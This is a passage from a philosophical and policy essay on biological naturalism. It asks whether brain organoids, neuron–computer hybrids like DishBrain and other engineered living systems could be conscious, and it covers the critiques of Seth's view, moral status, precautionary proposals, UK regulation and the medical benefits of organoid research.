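That "if" matters a great deal for organoids, because their cells largely arrange themselves and nobody has a wiring diagram beforehand, or usually afterwards. A chip designer, by contrast, needs a complete specification. The exclusion therefore doesn't seem to apply to organoids, anthrobots or the neurons in a hybrid, though it does seem to apply to the hybrid's electronics. A synthetic cell that engineers assembled molecule by molecule might need a full specification. If so, it would count as artificial despite being alive, and the line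 would separate grown things from specified ones, rather than living things from non-living ones.

Neural networks complicate this, because developers don't write their weights by hand either. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), an independent paper sympathetic to biological naturalism, considers the objection that training also "grows" a system. It answers that training adjusts numbers on fixed hardware to meet a goal set from outside, while an embryo builds its own body and metabolic boundary. An organoid is much closer to the embryo in this respect. But the paper also cites the idea that a mind must grow through a history of struggling to stay in balance, and an incubator removes most of that struggle for an organoid.

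Escaping the exclusion also does not make an organoid a good candidate for consciousness. Kleiner's definition requires only that no common description exist, so it provides no property to look for in an organoid. It could even be met for reasons unrelated to life. If some pain arises without any matching sensory input, as may happen in phantom limb pain, the third condition fails and biological naturalism counts as true under this definition. Conscious animals might also each have a formal description without sharing one, in which case an engineer could copy a particular animal.

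Seth might not want Kleiner's definition. He writes that if finer-grained functional descriptions turn out to underlie metabolism and autopoiesis, "then so be it", because life would still matter. Under the definition, a sufficiently general description of that sort would make biological naturalism false.

### Biology without the primacy of prediction

Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth about biology but not about prediction. His 2025 BBS commentary, *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, does not mention engineered life. He grants that the brain's best guesses may shape perception in complex animals, but he argues that it is a mistake to treat action as a way of making sensory signals predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live in a den for many years, ambushing prey, but he has to leave to mate and face a great deal of uncertainty. Staying in would reduce surprise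 but leave him without offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never receive any signal about whether they chose the right moment.

In *Being You*, Seth answers an older version of the objection by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith responds that reproduction isn't about keeping anything the same. His response seems right as an objection to the most ambitious claims for the free energy principle. But Seth can still say that prediction serves bodily regulation, the part of his account that deals with emotion.

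The disagreement changes how one reads DishBrain, whose designers relied on the free energy principle. If prediction is not primary, DishBrain's longer rallies show that the culture adapted to feedback, but they have no special connection to life or experience. Godfrey-Smith's alternative would shift attention to how a system is built. In a passage that de Weerd quotes, he wrote that a conscious artificial system "would have to be set-up in a fairly brain-like way", with something physically similar to the relevant features of nervous systems. Organoids have the right cells for this, but most lack a brain's large-scale organisation.

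Baltieri and Kanai (2025) also reply to Seth in *Steam-engine naturalism*, a preprint whose abstract calls his use of predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle "problematic" and mentions no organoids. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, cite that preprint for the principle that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the relevant structure it lacks. They argue that calling something a simulation isn't enough, because a computer might physically realise the same internal organisation as a brain, with states that make a real causal difference inside the machine. If consciousness depends only on such organisation, they argue, it doesn't matter whether the system is biological.

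One can apply the commentators' test to a detailed computer simulation of an organoid. Seth could say the missing ingredient is metabolism, which the simulation would certainly lack, but he would then have to explain what metabolism adds to the organoid's experience, if the organoid has any. His published argument uses emotion and valence to explain this for a regulated body, but it is much less clear about cells in a dish.

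### Predictions that someone could test

The preprint *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* argues that proponents of biological naturalism must produce testable predictions, or the dispute may never end. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) independently make the same demand in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, and divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious, because of what it is made of. According to Type B, biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that machines can't achieve.

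Some commentators argue that nobody could test Type A. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in the same way, and the patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious. A Type A theorist may say that the experience has changed or gone, but no experiment could reveal this, because scientists ultimately check measures of consciousness against what people report and do. A blind patient has already reported simple visual experiences produced by electrodes in the visual cortex, and Type A would allow someone to doubt even those reports.

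If the surgeons used organoid tissue instead of a chip, the patient's experience would be more likely to survive under Type A, but the patient would say the same things with either implant. This extension isn't in the paper, which mentions embryos but not organoids. The extension suggests that even the most favourable experiment with living implants couldn't show that the living material made the difference. Klatzmann and Doerig nonetheless accept that Type A could be true.

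Type B is testable if its supporters can show that a feature is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that machines couldn't do the equivalent. Digital computers can't follow continuous, chaotic dynamics exactly, but they model the weather well enough to capture how hurricanes form, so supporters must explain why exactness would matter for consciousness.

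Organoids and hybrids could help with the question of uniqueness by letting researchers compare what a neuron culture and a silicon device each do with the same signals. They would be much less useful for showing relevance, because no one can ask a culture whether its experience has changed. Evidence of relevance would have to come from people and perhaps other animals. Klatzmann and Doerig also warn that attributing consciousness too readily to living things such as embryos creates its own ethical problems, and this warning applies equally to organoids.

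### Two kinds of biological naturalism

A year after describing the self-repairing robot, Schwitzgebel separated two "flavors" of biological naturalism in the independent blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). The distinction leads to a choice about simple organoids. Supporters of Flavor One think computers will never match some broad ability that consciousness requires, such as a frog's capacity to cope with a complex world, because that ability depends on something biological. Supporters of Flavor Two think a computer might do everything a frog does and still not be conscious, because it lacks some fine-grained material process.

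Schwitzgebel finds neither Flavor One nor Flavor Two compelling. Flavor One needs an ability that is both necessary for consciousness and out of reach for computers, but the leading scientific candidates, such as a global workspace, look achievable for computers. Flavor Two has trouble accounting for conscious aliens. If sophisticated life has evolved elsewhere from different materials, it would be strange if only creatures made like us were conscious. Anyone who accepts that such aliens are conscious must then explain why silicon chips are too different from us to be conscious. Flavor Two also separates consciousness from any important role in an animal's psychology.

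The post is about computers and doesn't mention organoids, so what follows is an inference. On Flavor One, living cells help only by letting a system do sophisticated things. A simple organoid doesn't do them, so it gains little from being alive. On Flavor Two, it gains more, because it already has neurons with their ordinary chemistry and metabolism. It therefore meets a requirement that every digital computer fails, though it may still lack something else that consciousness needs.

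Seth's preference for worrying about organoids fits Flavor Two better, because a conscious organoid would have experience with almost no psychology around it. However, one natural version of Flavor Two is Type A, which Klatzmann and Doerig consider untestable. The two distinctions don't match exactly, though. Some fine-grained biological processing might be unique and testable without visibly changing what an animal can do, and that would be both Flavor Two and Type B. This may be the most promising position for someone who shares Seth's worry, provided they can say what the processing is.

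Seth himself distinguishes two readings of his preferred scenario. One ties consciousness to functions that by definition involve a particular material, as digestion involves real food. The other ties it directly to intrinsic properties of living matter. He says his case is neutral between them, since what looks intrinsic at one level may be functional at a finer one. This is reasonable as a view about where science might lead, but it leaves open how much being alive strengthens the case that an organoid is conscious.

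### Hybrids and other unconventional machines

Hybrids can combine living tissue with the sophisticated functions that an organoid lacks, so they avoid part of this choice. The preprint *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on the BBS article, argues that convincing limits on what conscious things could be made of are very unlikely. Its abstract cites "hybrids between evolved and engineered materials", bodies that operate in unfamiliar kinds of space, and surprising abilities in very simple systems.

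Hybrids make it hard to defend a sharp boundary between living and artificial. If a series of devices began with a culture of neurons and replaced a little more of it with electronics each time, there would be no obvious point at which the device stopped being alive. But the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the two ends of the series equivalent. In present hybrids, the living part is also easy to tell from the rest. Seth could say that any experience in DishBrain would belong to the neurons, with the electronics serving roughly as sense organs. A device whose chips did some of the processing on which consciousness depended would be a harder case, but no existing hybrid clearly fits that description.

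De Weerd gives organoid–computer hybrids more attention than most of Seth's critics do, and complains that biological naturalists say a conscious machine must be lifelike without specifying which machines would qualify. An organoid connected to a computer or a language model might have all the right components, including the biological properties Seth emphasises and the computational ones his opponents emphasise. But those components would fit together very differently than they do in an animal. A person's neurons do the thinking and depend on the body that the thinking helps to protect. In a hybrid, a language model could produce the conversation while the organoid contributed very little, so fluent speech would be poor evidence about the tissue. De Weerd says it is an open question whether these differences in organisation matter.

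The report also discusses whether life as a whole is the right requirement. Some biological naturalists claim only that certain biological properties are necessary for consciousness under the laws of nature, and a machine might have those properties without being alive. Neuromorphic chips that communicate in spikes are one possibility, though some resemble neurons much more closely than others. Tyler Brunet and Marta Halina propose another possibility: molecular machines that share fine-grained features of metabolism. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika challenge the line between living and artificial in a different way, arguing that life is itself computational. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts their argument with Seth's essay.

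If any of these non-living machines had the properties that matter, the second premise would be false as stated. A narrower premise, that consciousness requires certain properties now found mainly in living things, could still be true, and it would still make organoids somewhat stronger candidates for consciousness than today's language models. Researchers would then have to check each organoid or hybrid for those properties, because showing that its cells were alive would no longer be enough.

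## From possible consciousness to moral status and precaution

The conclusion of the reconstructed argument is that concern about artificial consciousness should focus mainly on engineered living systems. This could mean that organoids now warrant more concern than language models, or that organoids are more likely to be conscious than people had thought. Biological naturalism supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

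### Two readings of the shift

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a language model has no chance of being conscious if biological naturalism is true and a 10% chance if it is false, while an organoid has a 2% chance either way. Let *b* be someone's credence in biological naturalism, meaning how probable they think it is. Then:

P(model conscious) = b × 0% + (1 − b) × 10%

P(organoid conscious) = b × 2% + (1 − b) × 2% = 2%

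If *b* rises from 50% to 90%, the language model's chance of being conscious falls from 5% to 1%, while the organoid's stays at 2%. The organoid then ranks first, but only because the model's chance has fallen. The two chances are equal when *b* is 80%, so on these figures someone who thinks biological naturalism is probably true could still rank the language model first.

The organoid's own chance rises only if it is a better candidate when biological naturalism is true than when it is false. Suppose the figures are 3% and 1%:

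| Credence in biological naturalism | Language model | Organoid (2% either way) | Organoid (3% if true, 1% if false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | 2.8% |

Whether the last column is realistic depends on why someone accepts biological naturalism. Someone who thinks consciousness depends mostly on metabolism inside neurons has a reason to raise the organoid's chance of being conscious, but someone more convinced by Seth's points about regulating a body has a reason to lower it, because an isolated organoid has no body.

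If only the ranking has changed, a charity that funds work on artificial consciousness might move money from AI to organoids, but a regulator has no new reason to tighten the rules on organoids. The regulator would need evidence or arguments about organoids themselves.

Priority depends not only on how likely a system is to be conscious, but also on how bad its experience would be, how long it would last and how many such systems there are. If an organoid's experience would be neutral and a language model's would be miserable, the model could deserve more attention even if it were half as likely to be conscious. Numbers and duration could favour the organoid. Laboratories can grow organoids in bulk, and, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in *Neural organoids*, researchers have kept some alive for five years.

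The risks are also correlated across similar organoids. If 10,000 of them each have a 2% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious ones is 200, but it is more likely that nearly all of them are conscious or that none are. This is closer to Seth's earlier worry about "farms" than to a steady series of small harms. Counting subjects is even harder for language models, because it is unclear whether a model holding a million conversations would be one subject or a million.

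### Experience without valence

The argument's first premise, that consciousness confers moral status, is disputed when the experience is neither good nor bad. This dispute is pressing for organoids. In *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, Masanori Kataoka and colleagues expect that organoids would acquire neutral experience, if they can acquire it at all, before they could feel pain or pleasure.

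If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, such an organoid would have no welfare to protect. Joshua Shepherd holds a related view, that consciousness may have no value in itself but matters because it makes valuable experiences possible. Others think it is valuable in itself. Uriah Kriegel surveyed the debate and found general agreement that consciousness is valuable but serious disagreement about why. Kataoka and colleagues add that welfare might include more than experience, such as the use of basic sensory or motor capacities.

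Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, doubt that the problem would arise, because they find it hard to see how a subjective state could be neither positive nor negative. Experience may always be one or the other in people, whose brains are always regulating a body, but this is less safe to assume of an organoid. Seth ties valence to bodily regulation, so any experience an isolated organoid had might well be neutral, unless feeling begins in the cells themselves, as Nick Lane suggests.

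So Seth's worry about isolated organoids depends heavily on the disputed part of the first premise. It is also unclear what anyone would owe a being with only neutral experience. Nobody could hurt it, so any duties would presumably concern whether to create or destroy it. The case for protection is much simpler if an organoid could suffer.

### DishBrain and the risk of suffering

Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that systems like DishBrain, the neuron culture that played Pong, risk suffering if one takes seriously their makers' own theory, the free energy principle. Mark Solms, partly in work with Friston, adds to this theory the claim that growing uncertainty feels unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty feels pleasant. On that view, the unpredictable stimulation that followed each missed ball would have felt bad, if the culture felt anything.

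Milford and colleagues then apply four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering:

1. The system is conscious.
2. It has a model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
3. It has preferences, and thwarting them produces a state with negative valence.
4. It cannot distance itself from that state, which seems undeniably real to it.

They think the first condition is doubtful for DishBrain, which had far fewer neurons than the nearly 100 billion in a human brain. They consider a rudimentary self-model possible because self-models seem to help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and DishBrain adapts. Prediction errors would supply the negative valence. On the fourth condition, they see no reason to expect cultured neurons to be able to step back from an experience, since that ability seems to have evolved rarely. They conclude that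 DishBrain shows no clear evidence of suffering, but that more complex successors might suffer.

The argument depends on what Solms adds to the free energy principle, and DishBrain's makers can reject that addition while accepting the principle as an account of learning. The step about self-models is weaker still, because bacteria also adapt to changing surroundings. Seth's theory gives the argument only partial support, because missing the ball did not threaten the cells' survival.

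Still, the argument draws attention to whether engineers train living tissue with signals that might be unpleasant, which they can control. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that organoids designed to reproduce the brain's reward pathways may need particular attention. Kagan led the DishBrain work, so some of this concern comes from within the field.

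Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems that might suffer. Milford and colleagues think a ban on all related research may go too far. They would limit the number and type of neurons, the experiments and their duration until there is some consensus on what consciousness is, how to measure it and how much suffering is acceptable. Theories of consciousness differ so much that these temporary limits could last for decades. In reply to similar proposals, Kagan's team has argued that banning such research without evidence of consciousness could itself be unethical, because patients would lose its benefits.

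### The precautionary proposal and its critics

In 2021, Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning proposed a more general rule. According to Browning and Veit's *Regulating Possibly Sentient Human Cerebral Organoids*, the rule is that regulators should take precautions if an organoid has the neural architecture that at least one credible theory of consciousness treats as sufficient. Regulators would not have to wait for proof that the organoid is conscious or decide which theory is correct.

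Biological naturalism would never trigger this rule by itself, because it states only what consciousness requires. Seth's theory can give grounds for excluding software, but the grounds for including an organoid have to come from another theory. Integrated information theory might provide them at a very early stage. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that some interpretations of that theory set an exceptionally low threshold for minimal consciousness. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on who decides which theories are credible.

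Federico Zilio and Andrea Lavazza also favour precaution, but they object that a rule based on consciousness alone "could lead to an overestimation" of organoids' moral status. They want to add an ontological criterion, based on what kind of thing the organoid is. Two beings with equal consciousness could then have different moral status, which they think fits most people's intuitions. Browning and Veit read them as worrying, in part, that a conscious organoid might get more protection than a human being who lacks consciousness.

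Browning and Veit reply that precautions should be proportionate. An organoid with minimal experience would get minimal protection, mainly against suffering, and researchers could still use it in many ways. They add that a rule for organoids need not settle the status of patients in a vegetative state, who may recover, were conscious in the past and have families who care about them. They also see no good reason why ontological categories should matter morally, and suspect that the intuitions behind them reflect a bias towards humans.

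The point about patients seems right. Proportionality is harder to apply than Browning and Veit suggest, because it requires estimating how rich an organoid's experience is, and no current test can show whether it has any. Their objection to the ontological criterion fits Seth's theory well, since he gives no reason to protect human cells more than equally conscious mouse cells. Lavazza and Reichlin are more sympathetic to the idea that human origin matters morally. They would probably place a sentient organoid below the higher mammals in moral status, but allow that it might rank above a mouse or a parrot.

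Tomasz Żuradzki challenges precaution. Researchers might harm an organoid that has high moral status, or a ban might block valuable research on one that doesn't, and we need an argument for treating the first error as worse. The legal scholar Emily Jackson, in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, accepts this as a reason against a complete ban, but not against milder measures. Regulators could borrow the "3Rs" of animal research: replacing sentient subjects where possible, reducing their number and refining methods to cause less suffering.

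Wood and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the sceptics. They point out that heart organoids start to beat once they mature, and ask why brain organoids should develop many of a brain's functions but never consciousness. The comparison assumes that brain tissue can produce consciousness without the rest of the body, as heart tissue can produce a heartbeat, and sceptics deny this. But uncertainty about organoids should not be an excuse for treating them as non-sentient. Jackson warns that if it were, researchers would have an incentive not to find out more.

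### Guidelines and law

Current rules require very little of anyone growing an organoid in a dish. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines serve as an international benchmark, recommended exempting organoids from specialised review on the grounds that there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception. It also advised researchers to watch for ethical issues as the models became more complex. The ISSCR's (2025) update revised only the parts of the guidelines on embryo models grown from stem cells.

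Some institutions voluntarily go further and now have stem cell oversight committees review all their neural organoid work, according to an account in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*. But no international body monitors the field, according to the executive summary of Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), and university boards assess one project at a time.

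Three UK statutes come close to covering organoids:

- **The Human Tissue Act 2004** protects donors, mainly by requiring consent. It does not cover cells that have divided in culture, so research on banked cell lines falls outside it.
- **The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990** applies if a project derives new stem cells from embryos. Most organoid researchers use reprogrammed adult cells from a bank.
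- **The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986** applies if researchers put an organoid into a protected animal. The laboratory, the researcher and the project all need approval, and officials must weigh the expected harm to the animals against the benefits.

Jackson concluded in 2024 that no UK regulator had decision-making authority over organoid research, and proposed a specialist oversight committee. She then chaired the Nuffield Council's working group, which reported in May 2026. The group confirmed the regulatory gap but judged new legislation premature, because current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. The UK's Health Research Authority (2026) responded that organoid research falls within its remit if it involves people or their tissue.

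The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) mostly recommends voluntary measures. It says research institutions, including commercial ones, should keep a record of every organoid project. Funders, regulators and tissue banks should agree on what "sentience" means for organoids and identify features that might indicate it. The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals. Most recently, on 29 October, the Council set up a group to write best-practice guidance, which will not be law (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026).

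The group will consider organoids joined to computers, so the guidance may cover hybrids. Hybrids currently receive little oversight. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose how they intend to use them. Cortical Labs sells its CL1 for about $35,000. Ishida and colleagues warn that existing ethical guidelines may not suit such devices.

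Non-human and synthetic systems have even less coverage. The Nuffield report is about human cells, so it covers a DishBrain made from human neurons but not one made from mouse neurons, although Seth's theory gives no reason to treat them differently. The animal research law protects living animals, which presumably excludes a dish of mouse neurons. Anthrobots grow from cultured human cells, so they seem to have the same gap in coverage as organoids, while xenobots and synthetic cells are not human tissue. These systems are weak candidates for consciousness at present, so the gap matters less for them than for hybrids.

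An organoid inside an animal is the best-protected case, but it may also be the most worrying, because the tissue gains a body. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, describes how Kaganovsky and colleagues modified mice so that much of the cortex and hippocampus would not develop, then put human organoids in the empty space. Montojo (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, describes human cortical organoids that grew extensively in mice and connected with the animals' nervous systems.

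The law protects the transplanted tissue only indirectly, however, by protecting the mouse. Kataoka and colleagues think organoid consciousness is likely to appear first in transplants, and complain that ethicists often overlook it there. They also cite a study in which mice with human organoids showed stronger fear responses. That is a concern for the welfare of the mice whether or not the human tissue has any experience of its own.

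### Medical benefits and replacing animals

Precaution has a downside because organoids are already useful. Researchers infected brain organoids with the Zika virus and saw it kill cells that form neurons, an effect that had not appeared in mice. Jackson quotes them as saying that within two years they had found a drug to protect a mother's baby from infection. For Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, scientists watched neurons migrate abnormally in assembloids and found a drug that corrected this. According to the Nuffield report, that drug is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials.

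Organoids could also spare animals from experiments. British researchers used about 2.76 million animals in experimental procedures in 2022, and 41,418 procedures caused severe suffering. If an organoid has only a small chance of feeling anything and a mouse almost certainly feels pain, replacing the mouse looks like a clear improvement. A precautionary rule that made organoids harder to use than mice could therefore increase suffering.

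Organoids may spare fewer animals than they seem to. Jackson notes that journals often ask for confirmation in living animals, and transplanting organoids creates a new demand for animals. If organoids became sentient, the duty to replace sentient subjects would also become circular, with organoids replacing mice and mice replacing organoids. Birch suggests making the committee that advises on animal research responsible for organoids too, so that one body can consider both together.

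Scientists can sometimes avoid the choice by using simpler models. Lavazza and Reichlin recommend growing organoids without some of the structures that are key to consciousness, and not using any in which subjective states emerge. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025), in *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, suggest studying neural tissue from human embryos before consciousness could plausibly arise, which they put at no earlier than about the 24th week of gestation. Only people who accept embryo research can take this option, and the 14-day limit on such research in many countries currently rules out most of the period before week 24.

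The medical case is strongest for organoids that model a disease, and these often need no senses, body or training. It is weaker for biocomputing, whose developers hope to learn about memory and disease but also to outperform conventional computers. Patients would therefore lose relatively little if these developers were asked to justify the number of neurons and the kind of feedback they use in their hybrids, which are also the systems that engineers deliberately reward and punish.
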